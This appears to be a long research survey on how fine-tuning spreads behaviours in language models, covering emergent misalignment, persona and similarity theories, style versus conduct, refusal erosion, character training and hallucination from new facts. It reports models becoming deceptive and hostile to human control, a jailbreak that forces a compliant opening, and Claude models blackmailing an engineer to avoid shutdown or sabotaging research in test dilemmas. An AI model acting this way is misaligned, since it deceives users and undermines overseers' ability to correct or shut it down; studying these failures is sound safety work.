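In June 2026, the four researchers behind the Persona Hierarchy Model and two colleagues had offered a more mechanical explanation of emergent misalignment in *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization*. Every conversation contains the same template tokens, such as the assistant header. If training attaches a behaviour to these tokens, the behaviour will carry over to any other conversation.

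The two explanations are hard to separate because a model's internal state at the assistant header depends on both the header and everything before it. That state could itself represent a persona. The explanations still suggest different results in some experiments.

In Zhao and colleagues' 120 models, how widely a habit spread depended on the system prompt used in training. Shared tokens alone can't explain this, because the header is the same under every system prompt. The Piggyback Hypothesis could be extended to explain it by supposing that training ties some of the habit to a distinctive system prompt instead of to the header. In that case, any text that appears in every training example and nowhere else should keep a habit narrow, even if the text has nothing to do with a character.

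In an experiment with a different purpose, Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with a fixed system message. They then asked the model general questions unrelated to finance.

| Fixed system message | Misaligned answers under it | Under other system prompts |
|---|---|---|
| A session number | 57.1% | 48.8% |
| A random deployment code | 60.7% | 49.3% |
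| A date in 2031 | 60.8% | 40.3% |
| The role of a homunculus | 67.0% | 27.7% |

The number and the code barely confined the behaviour, even though both were very distinctive. The role of a homunculus (an artificial being made by alchemy) confined it much better. This favours the persona explanation, but the evidence comes from only one role, and its prompt was also longer than the others.

Changing the template when testing the model is another way to separate the explanations. If a behaviour is attached to the template's tokens, it should fade when those tokens are removed. On the persona account, it should persist as long as the model still answers as its default self. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) tested something similar on models that had become less safe after training on another model's outputs. Its experiments removed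 the start and end markers, the tags naming each speaker, or the whole template. Changing the format often changed how unsafe the answers were, but no single component accounted for the loss of safety. This counts against an explanation based on one special token, though several tokens could produce the behaviour together.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) provide evidence in *The Assistant Axis* that the default persona is more than a set of tokens. They had three models, with 27 to 70 billion parameters, answer questions in 275 roles and also as themselves, then averaged the internal activity over the answers, excluding the chat template. The main difference among the roles ran from fantastical characters such as bards and ghosts to evaluators and consultants, and the default assistant was close to the evaluators and consultants. They called the direction from the average role to the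 default assistant the Assistant Axis.

This direction also affects base models, which haven't been trained to write the assistant's turn in a chat. When Lu and colleagues pushed two base models along it and had them complete "My job is to", the models more often described supportive professions such as therapist or consultant. In longer chats with the finished models, the activity stayed near the default during coding and writing but drifted away when users described emotional troubles or pressed the model about its own nature. The chat template was the same throughout, so its tokens alone can't explain the default.

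OpenAI's work on GPT-4o supports the same conclusion. OpenAI gives the name "assistant persona" to the explanatory-writing feature that training on bad advice had weakened. This feature is active on the assistant header and, slightly, on the word "ChatGPT" in a system prompt. Strengthening it made answers clear and practical, and weakening it made them whimsical. At the header, the model seems to activate a manner of speaking that it also represents elsewhere.

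*Neologism Inoculation Prompting* (2026) connects this kind of state to spillover. The method uses a made-up word to label bad behaviour during training, in the hope that the model will show the behaviour only when the word is present. Some of the behaviour still appeared without the word. This spillover was generally larger when training had moved the model's state further in a direction associated with recklessness, measured at the start of an answer with no system prompt. The rank correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.94, each across only six versions of the training.

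Other results fit the idea of a persona less well. In *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), models learned to misbehave only in a "quarantine" setting marked by a special token. Negating the instruction that invoked this setting often still produced the misbehaviour, although its strength varied widely between training runs. If the models had learned the setting as a role, negating it should have prevented the misbehaviour.

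Zhao and colleagues also use the word "persona" rather loosely. Their vectors record whatever a system prompt changes just before the answer, so even a string of random characters used as a system prompt has a "persona" in this sense. Lu and colleagues, by contrast, kept only answers in which a judge could recognise the role.

### Closeness to the training context

A simpler theory involves no shared default. A habit may appear wherever the model's internal state resembles the one in which the habit was trained. Habits trained under a plain system prompt might then spread widely because plain prompts resemble many others.

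*Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (Kwon, Mammeri and colleagues, 2026) provides good evidence for part of this. The researchers fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters on harmful advice, always under the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." The smaller model then gave misaligned answers 48.1% of the time under the training prompt and 1.2% of the time with no system prompt.

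Other system prompts fell in between. For each one, the researchers compared the model's internal state just before answering with its average state on the training examples. The rank correlation between this similarity and the rate of misalignment was 0.89 for the smaller model and 0.77 for the larger. Similarity between the wordings of the prompts correlated less strongly, at 0.67 and 0.51. In a separate experiment on writing in capital letters, the correlations for internal similarity were 0.90 and 0.92, while similarity of wording did not help predict the behaviour.

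Kwon and colleagues predict which contexts will bring out a habit, whereas Zhao and colleagues predict how widely it will spread on average, so both could be right. They disagree about whether habits pass as easily from a role to the default as from the default to a role. Similarity alone implies that they should, because similarity is symmetric, whereas a hierarchy implies that they should pass more easily from the default to the role.

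Zhao and colleagues' two-stage experiment allows a rough check of whether similarity between contexts is enough to explain the spread. Training with no system prompt put goblins in 40.2% of answers under the three other prompts, while training under those prompts put goblins in only 0.4% of answers elsewhere. If the 0.4% average included the default context, as in their other tests, similarity alone can't explain the difference. The gap is also large for reward hacking (74.2% and 27.0%) but much smaller for sycophancy (60.5% and 46.1%). A hierarchy therefore seems to explain something that similarity doesn't, at least for some behaviours.

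### Evidence from larger models

Zhao and colleagues' models have 4 and 8 billion parameters and come from different families, so the weaker correlation in the larger one is weak evidence about the effect of scale. Lu and colleagues' results and OpenAI's assistant feature make it fairly safe to say that large models also have a default that can be found inside them. Neither study tested whether the default's distance from a training context predicts spillover in these models.

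The closest results on larger models come from experiments with GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 by Dubiński and colleagues, and these results don't fit a strict hierarchy very well. They trained the models on insecure code, then on up to 10,000 ordinary, helpful conversations. The second round of training repaired the models' answers to ordinary questions, but asking for a Python string, as in their experiments with mixed data, still brought back some of the misaligned answers. If every context inherited its behaviour from the default, repairing the default should have repaired the Python-string answers too.

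Defenders can reasonably reply that the first round of training also created a local habit tied to code, which the later conversations left alone. Dubiński and colleagues themselves write of "conditional personas". But then a context can keep a habit that the default has lost, and the Persona Hierarchy Model has no rule yet for when this will happen. A request for a Python string is also a rather bland instruction and doesn't sound much like a distant persona. The ordinary conversations probably matter more here, because they keep the default stable while the habit persists in other contexts. Zhao and colleagues deliberately do something similar with a penalty called persona-preserving regularisation.

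The ChatGPT case is the only one here from a very large product. It confirms that a habit rewarded under one system prompt can appear without that prompt, but it doesn't show that a shared persona was the reason.

The 200 cookery answers have no system prompt, so on this view they change the default directly. The assistant should become warmer, briefer and more likely to use bullets, even when a company gives it another role, such as a travel agent. If the training data had included a system prompt casting the assistant as an eccentric chef, more of the style would probably have stayed within that role. The prediction is weaker for a change of subject, because Zhao and colleagues defined contexts by their system prompts and leave open whether topics or earlier turns work the same way. If they do, the landlord may be more likely than the bereaved user to get the cookery style, because Lu and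 colleagues found that practical questions kept models close to their default, while messages about personal distress tended to move them away from it.

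## Whether a change of style brings a change of conduct

If a developer fine-tunes an assistant on accurate, helpful answers that are full of swearing, it will probably swear in unrelated conversations too. If nothing else changes, the effect is cosmetic, and users can ask the assistant to stop swearing. But the training may also have made it more likely to give dangerous advice, flatter users or comply with requests it used to refuse, and removing the swearing wouldn't fix those problems.

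The four explanations predict different things about this assistant:

- *If fine-tuning selects a style,* the assistant swears and its advice stays as good as before. Refusals could be an exception. Chen and colleagues produced them by retraining only a model's last layer, so an equally shallow change could presumably remove them.
- *If models learn accidental patterns,* conduct changes only where some feature of the prompt or the wording went together with that conduct in earlier training data.
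- *If models infer a speaker,* the assistant picks up whatever else people who swear a lot tend to do. It might become blunt and careless of rules, but it has no particular reason to start poisoning people.
- *If all contexts share one default,* the swearing appears in every role the assistant plays, along with any conduct that changed with it. This view is about how far a change spreads, so it doesn't say whether style and conduct will change together.

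### Training a model to swear

*Profanity causes emergent misalignment, but with qualitatively different results than insecure code*, a 2025 forum post, tests whether training a model to swear also changes its conduct. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct first described topics taken from Wikipedia titles. Another model rewrote the descriptions with frequent swearing, under instructions to keep the facts and the advice. Two models then checked the rewrites and rejected any that insulted the reader, added speculation or disparaged people and places. One copy of Llama was fine-tuned on the roughly 2,000 rewrites that passed, and another on the original descriptions. Both copies then answered the questions that Betley and colleagues had used to test for emergent misalignment.

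The judge model, which scored answers from 0 to 100 for how well they matched human values, was biased against profanity. It gave a 10 to a foul-mouthed but harmless introduction to the Svalbard seed vault. The author switched to another judge and told it that profanity didn't count as misalignment, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it. When the model being tested was offered a wish and asked for the complete FBI file on The Doors, a rock band, the new judge scored the answer 0.

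The author read the 75 lowest-rated answers. Ten were clearly malicious and two were merely selfish. The judge had marked down the other 63 for something else, such as rudeness, incoherence or unusual politics. For example, several answers about ruling the world included policies like a global minimum wage. The control model gave no malicious answers. Since the 75 were the worst of a larger set, the malicious share of all answers was presumably well below 10 in 75, or 13%.

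That change in conduct is small but probably real. The evidence is thin because one person did most of the reading, and relatives checked only ten of the ratings. Anyone could also tell from the swearing which model had written an answer. The swearing model was less coherent too, so some of its strange answers may be due to damage.

The author thought all the answers sounded like someone who swears a lot, and even the harmful ones resembled ordinary human nastiness more than the cartoon villainy of models trained on insecure code. The persona view predicts this. The author also reports that commercial models show some misalignment when a prompt tells them to swear, without any fine-tuning, so the association between swearing and misalignment seems to exist before the training.

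The author also raises the simpler possibility that fine-tuning changed only how often the model swears. Once an answer contains a swear word, the model has to continue a text that swears, and such texts are often hostile. If so, the original Llama should turn equally nasty when made to continue one of these answers from its first swear word. The author proposed this test but had not run it.

### Unpopular tastes and lavatory answers

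In *Aesthetic Preferences Can Cause Emergent Misalignment*, Woodruff (2025) reports that models misaligned by training on medical disinformation, lies or reward hacking tended to express unpopular tastes in art and music. Woodruff then reversed the experiment and fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on unpopular tastes alone, using data with no bad language. The model gave misaligned answers to 15.9% of the standard questions.

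In the control, the assistant expressed popular tastes in the same contexts and just as forcefully, and misalignment was notably lower. Unpopular tastes still raised misalignment when the assistant stated them mildly and explained them at length, so an aggressive tone wasn't the cause. Woodruff got similar results with Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct.

A taste is not quite a matter of style, because it would remain if the answer were rewritten in another voice. Still, nobody would call it harmful, and neither the persona view nor common sense gives a reason to think that liking ugly buildings makes a person dangerous. The persona view is more plausible if the model attributes these answers to someone who enjoys giving perverse replies. One reader proposed training on the same tastes expressed with embarrassment, which would suggest an honest person with odd preferences instead.

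Another reader asked whether the model had become harmful or just contrary, pointing out that accordion polka remixes and the theory that the Earth is flat are both unpopular. Asking about subjects on which the popular advice is bad would help tell the two apart, because a harmful model should give that advice and a contrary one should reject it. The standard questions don't separate the two very well. "How do I make a quick buck?" can elicit plainly dangerous advice, but asking the model to choose historical dinner guests mostly reveals its tastes.

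In *Will Any Crap Cause Emergent Misalignment?*, Bostock (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 nano on 200 short answers that were correct but scatological. In one training example, the assistant is asked what one might find on a pavement and says dog poo. Bostock then sampled 200 replies to each of eight standard questions. Harmful replies were rare, but more common than in a control model trained on normal answers to the same questions. Some had nothing to do with excrement, such as one that encouraged a user to mix household cleaning products, which is dangerous.

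The control was necessary because Evans commented that fine-tuning on harmless data can by itself produce 1 to 2% misaligned answers on these questions. But it was imperfect, because the loss fell from about 6 nats to about 1 on the scatological answers and only from about 3 to about 1 on the normal ones. The scatological data had therefore changed the model more, and perhaps any change of that size would have had the same effect.

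Another reader's experiment makes this less likely. The reader rewrote the scatological answers in the language of mystical non-dualism, so that a question about crop yields got the reply "The farmer spreading manure is consciousness fertilizing itself as earth." These answers were odd but not malicious. The loss on them started even higher, at about 7 nats, but the model did not become as misaligned. Surprising answers are apparently not enough, and it seems to matter what they are like.

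All this is suggestive at best. Bostock did the original work in an afternoon, on a very small model. The explanations are also rather too easy to produce. One reader proposed that safety training is fragile because pretraining contains so little text like it. Another proposed that pretraining contains so much text by assistants that a model recognises these answers as coming from something else. The second reader admitted to being worried that opposite premises led so easily to the same result.

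### Harmless data that weakens refusals

Refusal is probably the conduct closest to style. A refusal is usually clear from the first few words, and in an ordinary fine-tuning set every answer begins by helping. Training on two hundred cookery answers makes helpful openings more likely, with no refusals in the set to balance them. One standard jailbreak uses the same link between a reply's opening and refusal by adding to a harmful request an instruction to start the reply with "Sure, I am happy to help!"

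Fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken a model's refusals. Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, trace this finding to a 2023 paper by Qi and colleagues, whose title states that fine-tuning compromises safety "even when users do not intend to". In 2024, He, Xia and Henderson published a method for identifying which harmless examples make a model easier to jailbreak. Harmless examples must therefore differ in how much they weaken refusals, and the question is why.

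The form of the fine-tuning data seems to play some part in how a model's conduct changes. Habibe and Jin (2025) report in *Accidental Misalignment* that structural and linguistic patterns in apparently benign datasets correlate with greater vulnerability to attack. This correlation can't show that the patterns cause the vulnerability, because datasets that differ in language usually differ in subject matter too.

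*When Style Breaks Safety* comes closer to a controlled test. The researchers kept the underlying request in each training instruction the same but wrote it in several versions, including one with the style removed, one that asked for a list and one that asked for a poem. Training on a single style made attacks succeed more often, and mixing in more examples without the style reduced the increase. It made little difference whether the words asking for a list came at the beginning or the end of the instruction.

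The researchers then added examples of safe behaviour to the training data. These preserved refusals best when they were in the same style as the rest of the data, and 50 of them were enough to balance safety and learning the style reasonably well. This favours the view that models learn accidental patterns, in this case apparently an association between requests for lists and complying. If training on lists had given the assistant a generally careless character, safe examples in any style should have corrected it about equally well.

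Similarity to the training data also matters when the data is harmful. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) measured how far each test prompt lay from the centre of the training data in the original model's internal representation. The fine-tuned model tended to give more evil answers to prompts closer to the centre, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and evilness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The format of the training data also made a large difference. The researchers conclude that emergent misalignment is fundamentally different from a change of persona.

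That conclusion seems too strong if it is meant to rule out every version of the persona view. A model could have taken on a bad character that appears most readily near the subjects it was trained on, and a correlation of −0.73 leaves much of the variation unexplained. But the result counts against the simplest version, in which a new character appears equally in every conversation.

### Ordinary task data

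Most people fine-tune an assistant to do a job, with data that is neither obscene nor perverse. Vennemeyer and colleagues studied this case by training models on school maths problems, engineering questions, legal reasoning and cybersecurity answers. They compared SFT with five other training methods and stopped training at fixed amounts of text, from 25,000 to 800,000 tokens.

The researchers tested for a change of character using statements that express Machiavellianism, narcissism or psychopathy (the "Dark Triad"), and recorded how often the model's response matched the trait. After small and medium amounts of training on maths, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct mostly showed no shift distinguishable from chance. A clear shift appeared only at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, and was largest with supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The legal data produced a smaller shift. Two methods that constrain the model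 in different ways produced virtually none.

Scores for truthfulness, toxic language and gender bias stayed roughly level while the Dark Triad scores rose. Vennemeyer and colleagues take this to mean that the training had brought out one specific persona. It's not obvious why training on correct answers to school maths problems would bring out a narcissistic one. Agreeing with a statement on a questionnaire is also different from mistreating a user, so the result is better evidence that the model changed measurably than that the change was harmful.

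Their averages for Llama don't support their claim that SFT is consistently more vulnerable to jailbreaks than the other methods. After training on maths, attacks succeeded 8.5% of the time with SFT, a lower rate than with four of the five alternatives. These figures average over all amounts of training and five kinds of attack. SFT did look worse at the larger amounts of training, especially under a jailbreak that asks the model to play a character with no restrictions.

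The 200 cookery answers would come to about 15,000 tokens, or 45,000 if the developer trains on them three times. That is near the bottom of the range, where Vennemeyer and colleagues could hardly detect any change of character. But the amount of text is a poor guide on its own. Bostock's 200 answers were mostly a sentence or less, so they can't have exceeded a few thousand tokens, yet they had some effect. The two experiments used different models and tests, but together they suggest that bizarre answers can change conduct with less text than ordinary ones.

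### Business skills and honesty in Claude

The best-known case from a commercial product, the business training that made Claude Opus 4.7 more dishonest, concerns conduct rather than style. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its successor, Claude Opus 4.8, reports that honesty improved markedly when the model worked as an agent. For example, it was much less likely than any earlier Claude model to leave flawed code unreported. The improvement may have several causes, because the two models also differ in other ways. Opus 4.8 was more capable, took fewer reckless actions and, before Anthropic added its safeguards, was somewhat easier to manipulate through instructions hidden in material it read.

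The case also provides little evidence about tone. Selling and negotiating reward particular conduct, and a model could learn from them to distort the truth slightly without changing its usual style. The system card has a small example of conduct and style changing separately. Opus 4.8 refused harmless requests much less often than Opus 4.7, but Anthropic noticed a tendency to make refusals too elaborate.

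### Judges, thresholds and lost ability

The swearing experiment might have looked alarming if its author had trusted the judge. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) tried to measure changes in conduct more carefully. They fine-tuned eight open-weight models on each of 13 datasets known to cause emergent misalignment, then tested them with 3,202 prompts covering eight kinds of bad conduct. They left out test prompts on the subjects of the training data, so that a model trained on bad medical advice wouldn't count as broadly misaligned for giving more of it.

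Some bad conduct is common even before fine-tuning, which leaves less room for it to increase. They therefore measured each change as

Δ = (r_after − r_before) / (1 − r_before)

where r is the share of answers that show the conduct. Zero means no change, and 1 means that every answer is now bad. Gemma 4 31B, for instance, already denied facts under pressure about 70% of the time. Harmful training raised this by about 12 points, which is roughly 0.12/0.30, or 0.4. Readers who see only the 0.4 could easily imagine a much bigger change.

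Each harmful dataset had a matching control model trained on harmless answers. The control used the same prompts in all but one case. The table gives the average change for each kind of conduct.

| Conduct | Harmful answers | Harmless answers |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | 0.429 | −0.114 |
| False claims of fact | 0.254 | 0.029 |
| Discrimination | 0.236 | −0.007 |
| Hostility to human control | 0.232 | 0.002 |
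| Abusive language | 0.213 | −0.001 |
| Dangerous content | 0.175 | −0.016 |
| Sycophancy | 0.127 | 0.000 |
| Help with weapons of mass destruction | 0.042 | −0.021 |

Narrow data with good answers had almost no effect on conduct, apart from making the models somewhat less deceptive. The one large exception was Ministral 3 14B, which reached 0.275 after training on secure code, the only control dataset whose prompts differed from those of its harmful counterpart. These results don't settle whether a change of style changes conduct, because the controls replaced bad content with good but weren't written in an unusual style.

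Models with the same misalignment score can behave differently. Domingues and colleagues also put the eight standard questions to all 104 of their harmful fine-tunes. The resulting rate was a fair guide to the overall amount of misalignment, but among pairs of models with identical rates, 68% differed by more than 0.20 on at least one kind of conduct. Fine-tuning on insecure code, for example, gave an average rate of zero across the eight models, although it made them noticeably more likely to give stereotyped answers. Woodruff's 15.9% could likewise represent any of several mixtures of conduct.

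Fine-tuning can also make a model less capable, and its wrong answers may then look dishonest. Ministral was the most misaligned of the eight models and lost almost 7 percentage points on tests of ability, so some of its apparent misalignment may be incompetence. Lost ability doesn't explain the general pattern, though, because changes in ability were only weakly related to the four kinds of conduct that depend on knowing a correct answer, with correlations no larger than 0.27 in size. Domingues and colleagues also excluded incoherent answers. In Qwen3 8B the share of coherent answers fell by more than 26 points, so its results describe only the answers that remained.

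Earlier work had found that the reported rate of misalignment can change considerably with the choice of judge and the score below which an answer counts as misaligned. These choices mattered less here. Across 15 combinations of cut-offs for misalignment and coherence, the order of the models hardly changed, and the two judges ranked all eight models identically.

However, the two judges agreed with each other more than with a human reader, so their agreement doesn't establish that they were right. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, they scored 0.80 with each other but only about 0.6 with the human. This comparison is slightly unfair to the judges because the human reader's sample deliberately included many difficult cases. For deception, which increased the most, agreement with the human fell to 0.44 for one judge and 0.36 for the other, based on a small number of answers.

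The form of a reply can also mislead a judge. When a user asked "Are you sure?" and the model replied with a single letter, a judge that hadn't seen the original question could rate the reply incoherent. Domingues and colleagues fixed this by showing the judge the earlier exchange. A bias against swearing would be harder to fix, since two judges could share it and agree perfectly. The 49 datasets that Domingues and colleagues collected include both Woodruff's unpopular tastes and Bostock's scatological answers, but they used neither in these tests.

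## Whether hand-written questions and answers can be enough

Writing demonstrations by hand is an obvious way to give an assistant a new manner. A cook could write the 200 cookery answers in a week or two, and LIMA suggests that even a base model needs only about a thousand good examples to become a presentable assistant. But besides good replies to short questions, people usually want the assistant to keep its character while it uses tools, admit when it doesn't know something, and act sensibly in situations the examples don't cover.

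### Situations that the examples leave out

Suppose a supermarket puts the cookery assistant in its app, where it can check the stock and email customers. None of the 200 answers shows it doing either, and none shows it reading a ten-page catering contract or replying for the fifth time to somebody who is losing patience. Its behaviour in these cases depends on what it learned earlier and on how far the new style spreads.

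A useful test of this uses models from a project by Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025), in *Open Character Training*, which also produced the sarcastic and poetic refusals about steroids that Lambert reports. The researchers gave each of 11 personas to three assistants with 4 to 8 billion parameters. Their method has three stages:

1. *Constitution.* The researchers write about ten statements in the first person. The humorous persona's list includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter".
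2. *Distillation.* A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, reads the constitution and answers a set of prompts in character. The model in training answers the same prompts without the constitution. Preference training then makes the in-character answers more likely than the plain ones.
3. *Introspection.* The model now writes 10,000 texts about itself, such as a Wikipedia-style biography, and 2,000 ten-turn conversations with a copy of itself. SFT on these 12,000 transcripts completes the training.

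People write only the constitution and some of the prompts, and models write all the answers.

Maiya and colleagues tested whether a persona still appears in a conversation that starts without it. The original model answered a question in its usual voice, the user wrote "Tell me more", and the fine-tuned model wrote the next reply. A classifier then predicted which of the 11 personas had produced that reply. Its F1 score, which is 1 for perfect identification, was 0.66 to 0.84 after distillation alone and 0.86 to 0.95 after distillation and introspection. The ten-turn conversations in the introspection stage may have helped by showing the persona over many replies, but that stage also added thousands of descriptions of the character.

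A forum post from May 2026, *Character trained models can struggle to generalise*, tested ten of these personas outside chat. Its author gave each model a long system prompt, a set of tools and a task, then simulated the tools' responses until the model sent an email. The same classifier, run on only the body of the email, scored 0.29 to 0.55, compared with 0.86 to 0.94 on ordinary chat answers. Guessing would score about 0.09.

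The classifier had learned from chat answers, so it might miss sarcasm in an email that a person would recognise. This is probably not the main reason for the drop. In a follow-up, the author removed the tool-use instructions and simply asked the models to draft the email. The results suggested that most of the gap came from the tool-use setting and a smaller part from the email itself. Some loss of character may be welcome, since most customers want a plain delivery notice. But a developer who needs a trait to appear in every setting can't rely on chat tests alone.

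Anthropic had a similar problem with its models' conduct. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly all the training tasks meant to make Claude 4 harmless were chats without tools. This training was sufficient for chat, but when the models acted as agents in fictional dilemmas, they sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers later added tool descriptions and more varied system prompts to some of these tasks, without changing the users' requests. Although the tools were of no use for the tasks, Claude's behaviour in the dilemmas improved noticeably faster during RL. Even fairly superficial variety in the training context apparently helps a model apply what it learns to other situations.

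Examples of one trait also leave out most of the model's other traits. *Side Effects of Character Training* (2026) examined this in the 11 versions of Qwen 2.5 7B that Maiya and colleagues had released. A group of models responded to moral dilemmas and judged one another's responses against each of the 11 constitutions. The researchers turned each model's resulting score t into a rating:

Elo = 1500 + 400 log₁₀(N t)

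where N is the number of models. Training on a trait raised the rating for that trait by 156 points on average, which means that t became about 2.5 times as large.

Training on any trait except goodness also lowered the rating for goodness, even when the trait was being loving. The sarcastic model gained 140 points when rated against the constitution for a malicious saboteur, more than the 115 gained by the saboteur model. A system prompt asking for sarcasm had no such effect, apparently because the judges saw that those answers were obviously a performance.

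These results come from one small model. The scoring method also gives more weight to judges that score well on a constitution, and the paper acknowledges that a model that is good at sabotage may not be a good judge. The sarcasm result is therefore less secure than the general finding that training on one trait changes others.

### Text unlike the model's own

Two hundred answers by one cook will sound alike, but this isn't necessarily a weakness. Li and colleagues fine-tuned CodeLlama-7B, a coding model, on different sets of programming answers. It solved 26.6% of test problems at the first attempt after training on answers by many human authors, 29.8% after training on GPT-3.5-turbo's rewrites of those answers, and 31.0% after training on answers GPT-3.5-turbo had written from scratch. The three sets were of similar quality, but the machine-written ones were more uniform. Training on answers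 from Llama 2 13B, which were about as uniform but much less helpful, gave only 26.4%, so uniformity did not make up for poor content.

These tests measured whether the model solved problems, not whether its style appeared where it wasn't wanted. The cook's consistency may well make warmth easier to learn, but it will also make accidental patterns easier to learn, such as a fondness for the word "lovely".

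Hand-written text also differs from what the model itself would have written. One measure of this difference is perplexity, the exponential of the average loss per token, which is lower for text the model predicts better. In *I Learn Better If You Speak My Language* (2024), two assistants, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v2 and Llama2-13B-chat, gave much lower perplexity to answers from language models than to human answers to the same questions. The assistants also performed better after training on answers from GPT-4 or Claude 3.5 than after training on human answers. The researchers hypothesised that a model learns better from familiar text, but the stronger models may simply have written better or fuller answers.

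SFT tends to push a model hardest towards wording it is unlikely to produce, so a cook's unfamiliar phrasing should change the model more than its own phrasing would, including in ways unrelated to the lesson.

Training on a model's own text might avoid this, and Maiya and colleagues do this in their introspection stage. In 75 to 88% of comparisons, a judge model found the finished models' answers more coherent than those of models trained with distillation alone. But introspection both adds data and changes its source, so we can't tell from this comparison which of the two helped. Maiya and colleagues suggest varying the amount, diversity and source of the data to find out.

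*A list of research directions in character training*, a forum post, still treats whether to train a model on its own text or another model's as an open question. It also warns that a model with hidden aims could write well-behaved answers because they serve those aims, and that training on these answers would then strengthen the link between the aims and the good behaviour.

### Facts that the model doesn't know

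Suppose the cook mentions that a village holds its cheese fair in the second week of October. If the fair did not appear in the model's earlier training data, the model can lower its loss by memorising the date or by becoming more likely to state a plausible date for any fair. The second change teaches the model to make things up, even though the cook's answer was accurate.

In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) tested how fine-tuning on unfamiliar facts affects PaLM 2-S, a Google base model. They asked the model each factual question many times, varying the example questions in the prompt, and classed a fact as unknown if the model never answered correctly. They then fine-tuned the model on equal-sized datasets with different shares of unknown facts.

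The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. As it did learn them, it got worse at answering other questions. A linear formula fitted its test accuracy, in per cent, quite well (R² = 0.86):

accuracy = 36.9 + 7.3k − 8.3u

Here k is the share of the training set made up of known facts that the model has learned to reproduce, and u is the same share for unknown facts. If half the set is unknown, a model that has learned only the known half should score about 40.6%. If it then learns the unknown half, its score should fall to 36.4%.

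The harm also spread to seven kinds of fact absent from the training data. For these, the two coefficients were 3.2 and −3.0. Stopping training after 5 to 10 passes through the data, instead of 50, avoided most of the harm, because the model had learned few of the unknown facts by then.

In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) argue that fine-tuning causes hallucinations mainly because new facts interfere with similar old ones, rather than because the model learns to answer whether or not it knows the answer. They taught Qwen 2.5 1.5B which countries invented places are in. Some places had realistic names, such as Bergadena (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random codes as names.

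After training with 10,000 realistic names, the model's accuracy on facts it already knew fell 10.3 points from its peak, compared with 2.1 points after training with 10,000 codes. With a million names it fell 39 points, while with codes it never fell more than 4. A general habit of answering should have formed in both cases, so interference explains the difference better than such a habit does. In a separate experiment with real facts, the researchers added a penalty that kept the model's probabilities close to an earlier version's. This reduced the loss of known facts from about 15 points to 2, and the model still learned nearly as many new ones.

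Kaplan and colleagues count an answer as a hallucination only if the model previously got that question right, so their experiments don't show whether the model also becomes more likely to attempt questions it could never answer correctly.

*Stick to What You Know* (Becker, Kemmler and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a base model already knew the claims in human-written answers. The study used 3,468 prompts and human-written answers from Open Assistant, a crowd-sourced collection. A language model split the answers into separate claims and, for each claim that required knowledge, wrote five questions. The researchers put each question to Qwen3-4B-Base twice. They counted a claim as known if at least two questions produced an answer supporting it and no more than two produced one contradicting it. About a fifth of the claims failed this test.

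They then made three training sets with the same prompts, each containing 1,777 answers and 302 refusals. The sets differed in whether the claims in the answers were known to the model. Each fine-tuned model wrote biographies of 500 people, which the researchers checked against Wikipedia.

| Known share of claims in training | Refusals | Correct claims | Correct share of claims |
|---|---|---|---|
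| 100% | 214 | 2,679 | 51.8% |
| 50% | 13 | 4,268 | 39.5% |
| 0% | 4 | 3,680 | 39.1% |

All three models trained on the same number of refusals, yet one refused 214 times and another only 4. In the first set, the assistant answered with things the model knew and refused when the model knew too little, so the model could learn to connect refusing with not knowing. The other two sets broke that connection by including unknown claims in the answers. This looks much more like a learned habit than interference, though both explanations are probably partly right. The training answers in the first set also contained more claims, 16.5 on average compared with 12.6 in the last, which weakens the comparison.

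The more cautious model was also less informative, with far fewer correct claims in total. An existing method called FLAME, which trains the model on the base model's own answers, which include its mistakes, did not solve the problem. After FLAME, 34.0% of claims in biographies were correct, compared with 36.0% after ordinary training on the human answers.

How the unknown facts are distributed matters too. Dang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs*, trained a small model on invented people with four attributes, such as university and year of birth. When the data on one attribute was entirely new, the model lost more than half its accuracy on that attribute for people it had already learned about. A few new facts did much less harm when the data also contained known facts of the same kind. Adding a small amount of known material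 near the end of training repaired much of the damage.

This is a particular problem for a dataset about a single restaurant, whose opening hours, suppliers and prices may all be new to the model. Ordinary recipes carry less risk. When Kaplan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 15,000 everyday instructions and answers, its accuracy on a set of known facts fell only from 82.0% to 79.5%. Two hundred answers about custard and pastry would probably lower accuracy by less, as long as the developer didn't repeat them too many times.

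Documents may be a better format for facts that the model needs to learn. Kutasov and colleagues taught models about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why, using either documents or chats with the same content. The models remembered more and invented less after training on documents. The researchers suggest that models are used to learning facts from documents, whereas chats in which an assistant confidently answers questions about facts unfamiliar to the model may teach it that this assistant makes things up.

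### Answers without reasons

Suppose a cook writes a fine-tuning example that answers a question about split custard in three short bullets. The cook may have kept the answer short because the reader is standing at a hot stove, or because the cook dislikes long answers. Only the second reason would also apply to a tax question, but the training data includes the bullets without the reason for them.

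Kutasov and colleagues provide the best evidence that reasons matter, although they studied conduct rather than style. They tested Claude Sonnet 4 in fictional dilemmas where it could blackmail somebody, sabotage research or frame somebody, and it misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. They then fine-tuned it on several datasets that Claude had written.

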